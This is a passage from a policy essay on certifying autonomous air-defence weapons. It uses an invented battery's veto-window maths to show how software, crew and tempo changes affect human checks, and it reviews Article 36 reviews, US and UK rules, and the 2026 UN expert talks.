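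| Crew | Posts, qualifications, and each operator's measured checking time | The duty roster |
| Training | Syllabus and date of the last exercise | The training log |
| Procedures | Order of checking tracks, alignment drill, handling of friendly flights | Document version numbers, and watching the crew work |

Changes are easiest to detect in software. A computer can calculate a short code from every byte of a program and refuse to arm the weapon if the code doesn't match the approved one. Hardware changes are harder to detect because they don't always involve new parts. Iran said the crew that shot down Flight 752 had moved its launcher without realigning it, which changed the configuration. Changes in procedure are the hardest to detect, because an operator can start checking the daily cargo flight in two seconds while the written procedure stays the same.

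New Pentagon rules make the software part of the record easier to keep. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that program with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that developers must keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. The inventory would show a new component but not a value changed from 12 to 9 in a settings file, so the record also needs to include the settings' values.

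The certificate should also list the values each requirement depends on. For example, whether the operator of the hypothetical battery finishes her checks in time depends on the veto window, her checking time, the order in which she works and the tempo. A technician about to change the window could then see from the list that the certificate depends on it, even if he doesn't know queueing theory.

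### Three seconds off the veto window

Suppose the authority allows up to 5% of checks to be late. With its original settings, the invented battery meets that limit up to about 2.87 tracks a minute, so the authority certifies it for 2.8. The enemy then acquires faster missiles. So that the battery can hit them farther away, engineers send out an update that cuts the veto window from 12 to 9 seconds and changes nothing else.

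A check still takes 6 seconds, so it now has to start within 3 seconds of the track appearing. Before the update, a check could be late only if the operator already had at least two other tracks to check. Now a single other track can make it late if she has only just started checking that one.

The late share follows from how often she is idle. At 2.8 tracks a minute, checking takes up a share r = 2.8 × 6/60 = 0.28 of her time, so she is idle at 72% of moments. For her to be idle at a given moment, two things must be true of the 3 seconds before it. She must have begun them with no more than 3 seconds of work left, and no new track can have appeared during them, because a new one would still be keeping her busy. If tracks arrive at random, these two things are independent. On average 0.14 tracks appear in 3 seconds, so the probability that none does is e^(−0.14). The share of moments at which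 she has no more than 3 seconds of work left is therefore 0.72 × e^0.14, or 82.8%. Tracks appear at random moments, so this is also the share that she checks in time. As long as the permitted wait is no longer than one check, the general rule is

on-time share = (1 − r)e^(tempo × permitted wait)

The same rule shows what happens if a new operator needs 7 seconds per check instead of 6.

| Configuration at 2.8 tracks a minute | Veto window | Check | Permitted wait | Late checks |
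|---|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 12 s | 6 s | 6 s | 4.7% |
| Updated software | 9 s | 6 s | 3 s | 17.2% |
| Slower operator | 12 s | 7 s | 5 s | 15.0% |
| Both changes | 9 s | 7 s | 2 s | 26.1% |

The update more than triples the late share, but every test of the launcher would give the same result as before because the veto still reaches it. The battery could now handle only about 0.9 tracks a minute within the 5% limit. The slower operator raises the late share almost as much, and a ministry that tracked software versions but not postings would miss the change of operator.

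Engineers could also reach 9 seconds through six half-second updates. Each adds about two percentage points to the late share, which a busy reviewer might reasonably call minor, but the first update already takes it to 6.9%, over the limit. A reviewer therefore has to recalculate from the certified requirement at each update, rather than ask whether the new version differs much from the last one.

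Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's safety analysis for the regulator stated that MCAS could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and the *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that several of the regulator's engineers had not known about the change.

The engineers who shortened the hypothetical battery's window may have been right, since a battery that fires too late can't protect the base. But their update made the base somewhat safer by making airliners somewhat less safe, and re-approval would give that decision to someone with the authority to make it.

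### What the law asks, and when

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers the review of new weapons and the conduct of attacks in separate articles. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Under Article 57, people who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means that limit harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. The attacking side must also cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

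A state must review a weapon's legality before adopting it, and particular people have a separate duty for each attack. A reviewer could find the invented battery lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beneath a busy air route, where 8 tracks a minute would make most checks late. The state could still adopt the battery but bar its use beneath such routes. The officer who switches it on would then have to find out which kind of place she is in and what is flying there at the time.

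A review can cover only the uses the reviewer thinks of. Under the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, Article 36 requires states to assess a weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. That is sensible, but expectations can be wrong, as they were for Patriot in Iraq.

The two duties also affect each other, because Article 57 requires only what is feasible. If a battery leaves an officer no time to check a track, she can truthfully say that checking wasn't feasible. A state could therefore reduce its officers' duties by buying weapons that act too fast for them to check, and only a review before adoption comes early enough to prevent this. Reviewers would have to determine whether the configuration leaves people enough time to take the precautions the law requires.

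It is also unclear whether the 9-second battery is "new", since the Protocol doesn't define the word. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapon reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. During the UN talks in 2026, Britain asked that a new review be required only for modifications with a "material impact" on how a weapon finds and engages targets, or on its expected effects, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under that test, a cut of 3 seconds would probably require a new review, while a cut of half a second might not.

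Many states do not carry out such reviews. Ukraine's delegate told the same meeting that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

### Putting human control into the review

When the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, published *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), some governments in Geneva wanted a new legal duty of human control and others thought national weapon reviews were enough. The group argued for both: states would accept the duty, and reviewers would check each new weapon against it.

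The group suggested questions for reviewers. Several ask what else might fit the target profile, the sensor data that a weapon treats as the sign of a target. This is a problem for the invented battery, which fires at anything its radar follows. Others ask whether the area and period of use are narrow enough for a commander to foresee the consequences, and whether the commander receives enough information afterwards to decide if the system should keep running. The last questions concern accountability, including for technical performance, which in the battery's case would lead back to whoever chose 12 seconds.

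The paper also supports reviewing the configuration as a whole. For example, if someone connects an armed drone under direct human control to a separate computer that selects its targets, the group wants a fresh review of drone and computer together, even if neither is new. It also wants one after changes to sensors or software, and warns that machine learning could make a system's analysis unstable, which would complicate the review.

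Article 36 acknowledges limits to its proposal. Its questions don't establish how much control is enough, and the answers depend on each other, since a weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on area and time. Reviewers would also have no specific basis for asking most of the questions without a new legal duty, which states have not yet created.

Almost all the questions are about whether a commander *can* understand the weapon, intervene or switch it off. Even a rigorous review would therefore establish only that the weapon can be controlled, and whether it is controlled in use would depend on the crew. The state would also be judging its own weapon, as it does now.

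### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed published rules, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment in this sense does not require manual control of the weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine performs. They find that the directive mostly concerns indirect control. It turns to direct control when a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, since the weapon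 must then stop or ask the operator.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials both before formal development begins and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary responsible for research at the first approval and the one responsible for acquisition at the second.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. These triggers are sensible but leave out much of the configuration. The table assumes that the invented battery originally needed senior approval.

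| Change to the invented battery | Listed trigger for a new senior review? | What would reveal the effect on late checks |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window cut to 9 seconds | Yes, if someone judges the change to the algorithm substantial | A calculation |
| Redesigned screen | No | Timed trials with typical operators |
| New operator | No | A timed examination of that operator |
| Instruction to skip hopeless tracks | No | A simulation, then a trial |
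| Move from the desert to an air corridor | Yes, if the environment differs substantially | Trials with airliners in the traffic |
| Enemy starts launching in bunches | Yes, if this is a new countermeasure | A simulation of bunched arrivals |

Under the directive, a change that doesn't trigger a senior review may still trigger more testing, and the armed services must watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for it. They must also develop training and doctrine, and make the interface readily understandable to trained operators. But the three officials who approve the weapon and its intended use do not approve a crew. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon in effect already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though its parts are scattered. A configuration record would put them in one place.

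The invented battery might not need senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel" targets. A battery guarding a base against missiles clearly seems to qualify, though it is arguable whether an aircraft with people aboard counts as materiel. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time and forces have used defences of this kind for decades. However, Patriot and Aegis, which are also defences of this kind, shot down the Tornado, the Iranian airliner and the Super Hornet. Officials only have to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must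 now be notified of every waiver.

Doctrine can determine whether the directive's stricter rules apply. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some weapons that could run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it doesn't need senior review if nobody intends to use it otherwise. A force could turn such a weapon into an autonomous one by rewriting its doctrine, without physically changing the weapon.

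The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revealed the change in June. The new chapter describes possible future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and predicts that AI will raise the tempo of operations. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The chapter doesn't alter any weapon's instructions, but a certificate that assumed the old tempo would need another review if units began to operate this way.

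On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. By early December, the 2023 version was still the latest available to the public. The Pentagon previously reissued its directives about once a decade. Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and was by then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the ten-year timetable had driven that year's revision, Breaking Defense reported. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon could use the yearly review to add crews and interfaces to the list of triggers, or to shorten the list.

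### The British rules

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024. As a Joint Service Publication, it is an internal rulebook that staff must follow, but it is not law. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2022, into duties for people who develop, buy and use AI. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer serious ones to more senior people.

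Because these duties continue after purchase, JSP 936 works better than a single approval for a weapon that keeps changing. But it applies to AI, while the American directive applies to autonomy in weapons. The invented battery uses a countdown, which doesn't require AI. Unless its radar software used machine learning, the battery could fall outside JSP 936, and an engineer could then shorten the veto window without any of the reviews JSP 936 requires. As a party to the Protocol, Britain would still have to carry out a legal review of the battery.

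The 2022 British policy that introduced the principles also accepts more than one form of control. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which it says could mean either supervising a system live or setting its limits beforehand. If a ministry sets the limits beforehand, people exercise control through those settings, so it is even more important to record them.

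### Crews, repairs and weekly updates

The 2017 collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors, shows how changes of equipment and crew can combine to make an accident more likely. The ship had a fairly new touch-screen steering system, and in the mode the crew was using, other stations could take over the steering on their own. Control moved by accident from the helm to the station beside it, and in the confusion the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy's investigators blamed complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedures. As DiNapoli recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy's report added that several sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different steering controls. They had the wrong training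 for this ship, and no rule required anyone to check the combination of crew and equipment.

Yet an authority cannot re-certify a unit from scratch whenever someone joins it. Suppose four operators share the hypothetical battery's post, each stays for a year, and the authority requires the 299 trials of the earlier example for every newcomer. At ten minutes a trial, testing would take about 25 working days a year for one battery. For a hundred batteries it would take 2,500 working days, enough to keep more than ten test teams busy all year.

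Civil aviation handles a similar problem by approving aircraft and pilots separately. A regulator certifies the aircraft type, and each pilot qualifies on it and returns to the simulator at set intervals. A ministry could do the same by having the record specify "an operator who has checked tracks in 6 seconds or less within the past six months" instead of a named person. This would handle individual skill well, but it would not have helped the *Gettysburg*, whose crew had hardly worked with the carrier's aircraft. The record would therefore also need an expiry date for joint training.

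Equipment also fails or goes missing when nobody can spare the time for a review, as on the *Gettysburg* and in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Airliners carry a list of the equipment that may be out of order and the restrictions that then apply. The invented battery could have a similar list. If it lost its link to the neighbouring units that report friendly flights, for instance, it would need the operator's approval before every shot until technicians repaired the link. Commanders under attack might override the list, but they would at least have to decide to do so.

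Software is harder to review because updates can arrive faster than reviews finish. The Pentagon's September instruction calls for programs to deliver updates through automated pipelines. If a team ships an update every week and a review takes ten days, the crew is always using a version that nobody has finished reviewing. The same instruction ties operational evaluation to the pipelines, which can help. A pipeline could run the late-check formula on every new version, and would have rejected the 9-second window within a second. But it would have to assume that a check takes 6 seconds. If an update rearranged the screen and slowed the operator to 7 seconds, the pipeline would calculate a late-check rate of 4.7% when the true rate was 15%. Interface changes therefore need trials with people, even when the code change is small.

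A re-approval system also depends on project offices knowing who will notice a change. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials from three of the ten told the auditors that they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps other offices follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

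### Secrecy

Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because the Protocol doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews and few do. Britain's delegate in Geneva saw particular value in encouraging states to share voluntarily how they review weapons, though this wouldn't reveal what they concluded. In the United States, the defence committees receive a yearly report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but the public has no equivalent. Even the targeting doctrine is publicly available only in its 2018 edition.

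There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who learned that the hypothetical battery fires after 12 seconds and that each check takes 6 seconds would know to launch in bunches. A ministry could still publish the form of its record, the list of changes that trigger re-approval, and the number of re-approvals and waivers each year, without revealing any of the values. Parliament could then ask why a weapon with forty software updates had never been re-approved.

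### How alike two units have to be

If the record fixes every detail, no two batteries will share a configuration. Ten items with only three variants each allow 59,049 combinations. Each battery would need its own certificate, and evidence from one could not be used to certify another. A battery with a 9-second window and an untrained operator would still count as the approved configuration if the record is too loose.

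The Pentagon recently set rules for when weapons that shoot down drones need another safety review. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum under which a completed review stays valid for the "same system, configuration and use case". The services do another only if a material change adds a risk. They will also share legal reviews and generally complete new ones within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of counter-drone guidance in November, apparently the same memorandum.

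Reusing a review for an identical configuration is good practice, and the memorandum's interim and time-limited approvals suit weapons that change quickly. The problem is who decides whether a change is material, and under what pressure. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and justify every refusal in writing, so it is easier for them to call a change immaterial. Delay can lead to deaths, but if officials also had to give written reasons for reusing an old review, they would at least face the same burden either way.

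Ranges work better than a general word like "material". The invented battery's record could allow any veto window of 12 seconds or more and any checking time of 6 seconds or less. Two batteries within those ranges would share a certificate even if their crews and radios differed, and the 9-second update would fall outside it without any debate over the size of the change. The authority has to understand the weapon well enough to choose the right values, and may need to test combinations at the edges of the ranges. It can use inspections and examinations to keep the software and the crew within such ranges, but it cannot do the same for the tempo, which depends partly on the enemy.

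## Setting an operating envelope: limits on targets, area, time and tempo

An authority cannot control how fast an enemy attacks, but it can set a maximum tempo in the certificate and specify what the crew should do when tracks arrive faster. The certificate then covers the configuration only within an operating envelope, meaning the limits on target types, area, duration and tempo within which a force may use it. An airliner's certificate similarly sets a maximum weight and speed, and a pilot who exceeds them can no longer rely on the flight-test results.

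People who favour this second answer accept that control depends on context, but argue that a force can often choose the context. The envelope also reduces the number of trials needed. Testers need not examine the hypothetical battery at 8 tracks a minute if its crew has to turn off automatic fire at a much lower rate. But someone has to recognise the limit during an attack and act on it.

### Deriving a limit on tempo

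The figure of 2.8 tracks a minute on the invented battery's certificate comes from tolerating 5% of late checks in the formula for random arrivals, 1 − (1 − r)e^r. No simple algebra turns this round to give r, but expanding e^r as a series shows how the late share grows:

1 − (1 − r)e^r = r²/2 + r³/3 + r⁴/8 + …

At low tempos the r²/2 term is by far the largest, so doubling the tempo roughly quadruples the late share. That term alone would reach 5% at r = 0.32, but the other terms add to it. With all terms included, the late share is 4.7% at r = 0.28 (2.8 tracks a minute) and 5.1% at r = 0.29.

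| Late checks the authority tolerates | Highest tempo (tracks a minute) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.91 |
| 5% | 2.87 |
| 1% | 1.35 |
| 0.1% | 0.44 |

To cut late checks from 5% to 0.1%, an authority would have to reduce the tempo to less than a sixth, or about one track every two and a quarter minutes. Few bases under attack could accept that. Somebody therefore has to decide how many aircraft the battery may fire on unchecked, because the formula can only give the tempo for a chosen limit.

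### Limits a machine can enforce and limits a person must judge

A machine can enforce a limit if its sensors measure the right quantity and its designers can set the value in advance. Other limits depend on facts that the weapon's sensors don't record. For the hypothetical battery, a machine can enforce only part of most limits.

| Limit | What the battery could enforce | What the commander would have to judge |
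|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fire only on tracks with a missile's speed and flight path | Whether a friendly jet could look the same tonight |
| Area | Refuse to fire outside a marked sector | Whether airliners have started using the sector |
| Duration | Require approval for every shot after two hours | Whether the situation has changed before then |
| Number of engagements | Stop after ten shots | Whether ten is too many in this place |
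| Tempo | Hold fire on tracks that the operator cannot check in time | Whether the enemy is about to attack in bunches |
| Civilians | Nothing directly | Whether any are in the area or on board |

Designers could build the tempo limit into the software without measuring an average, so that no officer has to watch a counter. The software could count the tracks the operator has on hand, fire automatically on those that appear when she has none or one, and wait for her approval on the rest. If no check took more than 6 seconds, the battery would never fire on an unchecked track. At 2.8 tracks a minute about 5% of tracks would need her approval, and at 8 a minute more than half would. This is a milder version of the reversed default, because the battery still fires automatically while she can keep up.

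Even a limit that software enforces depends on the accuracy of the system's information. The misaligned launcher in Iran's account of Flight 752 would have applied a sector limit to the wrong part of the sky. Restricting Patriot to missiles wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the software that misclassified the aircraft as a missile would also have enforced the restriction.

Establishing whether civilians are present is even harder. An airliner carrying tourists produces the same radar track as the same model carrying troops. The commander has to judge from flight schedules, reports from other units and the time of day, and her answer may be out of date ten minutes later. A certificate can require her to consult named sources before she turns on automatic fire and every hour after that, but it can't ensure that she reaches the right answer.

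### Proposals for choosing the limits

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Vincent Boulanin and colleagues wrote for the Stockholm institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorts measures for human control into three groups. Some apply to the weapon itself, for example by restricting its targets or the area and time in which it operates, or by giving people a way to shut it down. Others change the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones. The rest concern how people supervise the weapon and intervene.

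The sorting is useful because it shows that a ministry can control the surroundings as well as the weapon. But it doesn't give specific values for the limits, which a ministry needs before it can certify anything. The power to control the surroundings may also belong to someone else. For example, only a government, not the commander of the hypothetical battery, can close the airspace to airliners.

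Amoroso and Tamburrini would match the kind of control to the weapon and its use, through rules with an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, the place where a force deploys it and the way it works, including whether it learns or loiters in search of targets. The "then" part assigns one of five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
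3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

States would use levels 1 and 2 unless they had agreed internationally on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. Level 4, which the invented battery has, might be acceptable only for weapons that purely defend against objects such as incoming shells. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5. They think limits on area and time, which they call "boxed autonomy", make up for the absence of a person only if the box is so small that the targeting decisions are clearly the operator's own. Their borderline case is the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked. The operator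 needs to believe the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks which ones to hit.

Brimstone shows why an envelope can't replace control over individual attacks. But the five levels leave out time. The invented battery is at level 4 both at 1 track a minute, when the operator almost always finishes her check, and at 8 tracks a minute, when she usually doesn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that faster weapons will reduce supervision to an illusion, but their rules would need to include a tempo in the "if" part to prevent this.

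The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik puts more weight on the commander. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he divides control into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon and its settings to the task), context control, prediction and accountability. Context control means restricting the circumstances in which a weapon operates, above all where and for how long, so that its users can foresee the situations it will encounter. A commander unsure how the invented battery would respond to helicopters could confine it to a sector that helicopters don't use.

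Such limits fit how forces already use imperfect weapons, though the enemy also controls the context. A commander can limit the battery to one hour and a narrow sector, but five tracks can still appear in that sector at once.

Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) addresses operations that run too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to stay attentive. It adapts the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they later could not decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would take time to decide what a weapon may do in specified future situations and would accept responsibility for it. For example, the officer in charge of the hypothetical battery might state before a shift that it may fire automatically on fast, low tracks from the north but never on anything in the air corridor.

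The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient decides about her own body while the officer decides about people who never agreed to the directive. A doctor can also work out what a patient would have wanted when the illness doesn't match the form, whereas the battery would apply the officer's words literally to an aircraft she had not imagined. Writing the directive has the benefit of making someone responsible, but the officer still has to foresee the situations it will be applied to.

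### Limits in the UN drafts

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Limits on use can narrow that uncertainty, and diplomats in Geneva have spent years on how to word them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The latest Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had from 2024 to 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to SIPRI. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he kept revising.

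Under the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". People responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it can carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. States should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

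This is an operating envelope without numbers, and it omits tempo. Limits on engagements and duration together restrict only the average rate of fire. If the hypothetical battery may fire 28 times in ten minutes, the average is at most 2.8 shots a minute, but it could fire all 28 in the first two minutes. A limit on shots doesn't cap the operator's workload either, because she also spends 6 seconds on each track she vetoes.

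Setting such limits would not take a weapon outside the rules. According to United Nations transcripts, the chair explained on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that is given a category of targets and chooses within it still counts as a LAWS. This differs from a case where the staff planning an attack have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles. The invented battery probably counts as a LAWS too, since it can fire on any track in its sector while its operator does nothing.

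In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report that, unlike the December version, required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this requirement, along with testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. A weapon might still strike the bus after it had returned to ordinary service, whereas a tank remains a military target.

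When the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September, they argued longest over the paragraphs on control. One proposal would have required that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected with a hypothetical case much like the invented battery, in which threats to an air-defence system arrive within seconds, so a person could probably not intervene meaningfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC replied to concerns of this kind that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself.

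Singapore is right that nobody can veto a shot in two seconds, but its example is less conclusive than it seems. The operator of the hypothetical battery can intervene if the tempo is low enough. A state that buys a faster weapon has chosen to give up that intervention, and can at least state what limits it has set to replace it.

Delegates also disagreed about how firm the limits should be. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC thought all of them were necessary, and pointed out that none had a threshold such as a maximum area or duration. It joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements, which his latest suggestions had left out.

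### What the experts adopted and what they cut

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), by consensus on the night of 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and listed what had been removed. The earlier drafts and the chair's summary to the November conference's preparatory meeting confirm most of that list.

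| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Limits on use | Targets, duration, area, number of engagements | The same, according to Human Rights Watch | Measures specifying how people exercise control, according to the chair |
| Predictability and reliability | Absent | Required | Removed |
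| Traceability and explainability | Absent | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | People should give them due regard | Included | Removed |
| Testing | Realistic simulations | Realistic and variable environments | Not on Human Rights Watch's list of cuts |

"Predictable" and related terms were cut from the text very late. According to the United Nations transcript, the revised draft that the chair presented on 3 September still contained them, with added wording to explain what they meant. Some governments had reasonable doubts about the terms. Britain's delegate said that none of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. Australia, France and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because delegations kept asking how predictable a weapon had to be. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the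 text.

The cut matters for certifying an envelope because a limit is only useful if somebody can predict how the weapon will behave inside it. But the experts kept part of the idea. According to the chair's summary in the UN transcript, the risk-reduction measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Losing traceability probably matters more. Britain explained that the term concerns whether people can reconstruct how a system reached its output. Investigators would need to do this to find out why a weapon had fired outside its limits.

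Human Rights Watch may overstate one change on its list when it says the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law. The chair spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is narrower than before but could include more than IHL. Human Rights Watch is clearly right about ethical considerations, which appeared in the December draft. They were also among the elements that its delegate asked states to preserve on 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

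Testing probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch would have had good reason to complain about its removal, and the chair described "a broad range" of measures across a weapon's life. But he did not mention tests by name, and Human Rights Watch reports that the experts removed references to design and development, the stages when most testing takes place. Earlier in the week, the dispute was about how realistic the tests had to be. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia asked for the word "realistic" back, and Britain suggested simulations only "when necessary". Ukraine argued that human judgement and control depend on context, so simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. For the invented battery, that would mean simulating bunched tracks and a tired operator.

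The testing clause might not have bound anyone even if it had been left intact. It began with "should" in the December draft, and in March Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had asked for a change to the opening of that part because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

### What governments want from limits

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. There is a case for leaving the details to states, because no treaty could list the right figure for every weapon. A limit of 2.8 tracks a minute, for example, suits one battery with a 12-second window and a 6-second check. But a treaty could oblige each state to set a figure, record it and act when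 it is exceeded. Without that duty, a ministry could choose 8 tracks a minute and still say that people were in control.

Türkiye joined the consensus subject to conditions that its delegate put on record on 4 September. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and the text should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye understands the wording on mission parameters to allow a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. That is close to what certifying an envelope would involve, though Türkiye would not accept a new international duty to certify one.

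The United States objected more to the central phrase than to limits. In 2025 it argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that IHL did not require and that states understood in different ways, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It preferred to spell out the existing rules and specific measures for implementing them. In September 2026 it praised the balance of the chair's revised draft but asked for more work on how the text described the law. Its preference for concrete measures would suit a testing authority, which can check a time limit more easily than a concept.

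France was also ready to accept that draft, and reminded delegates that the draft was not a treaty. But a year earlier it had joined Germany and 40 other states in declaring the draft rules ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. France therefore sits somewhere between the states that resist new law and those that want it quickly.

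Austria wants binding rules. It told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text fell well below its expectations, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing. It fears that national interpretations will diverge, which is roughly what Russia's approach would produce. The ICRC also wants binding rules but does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. It would prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the rest, so its scheme would rely heavily on operating envelopes.

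Supporters of a treaty cite several totals that count different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including a majority of the convention's members. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention decides by consensus, so a few objecting states can block a decision there however many others support it.

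### The November 2026 decision

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting they hold every five years. Campaigners had asked in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

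The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to have "negotiate" in the mandate, the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The report names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying *The Guardian*, adds that Russia drew out the proceedings.

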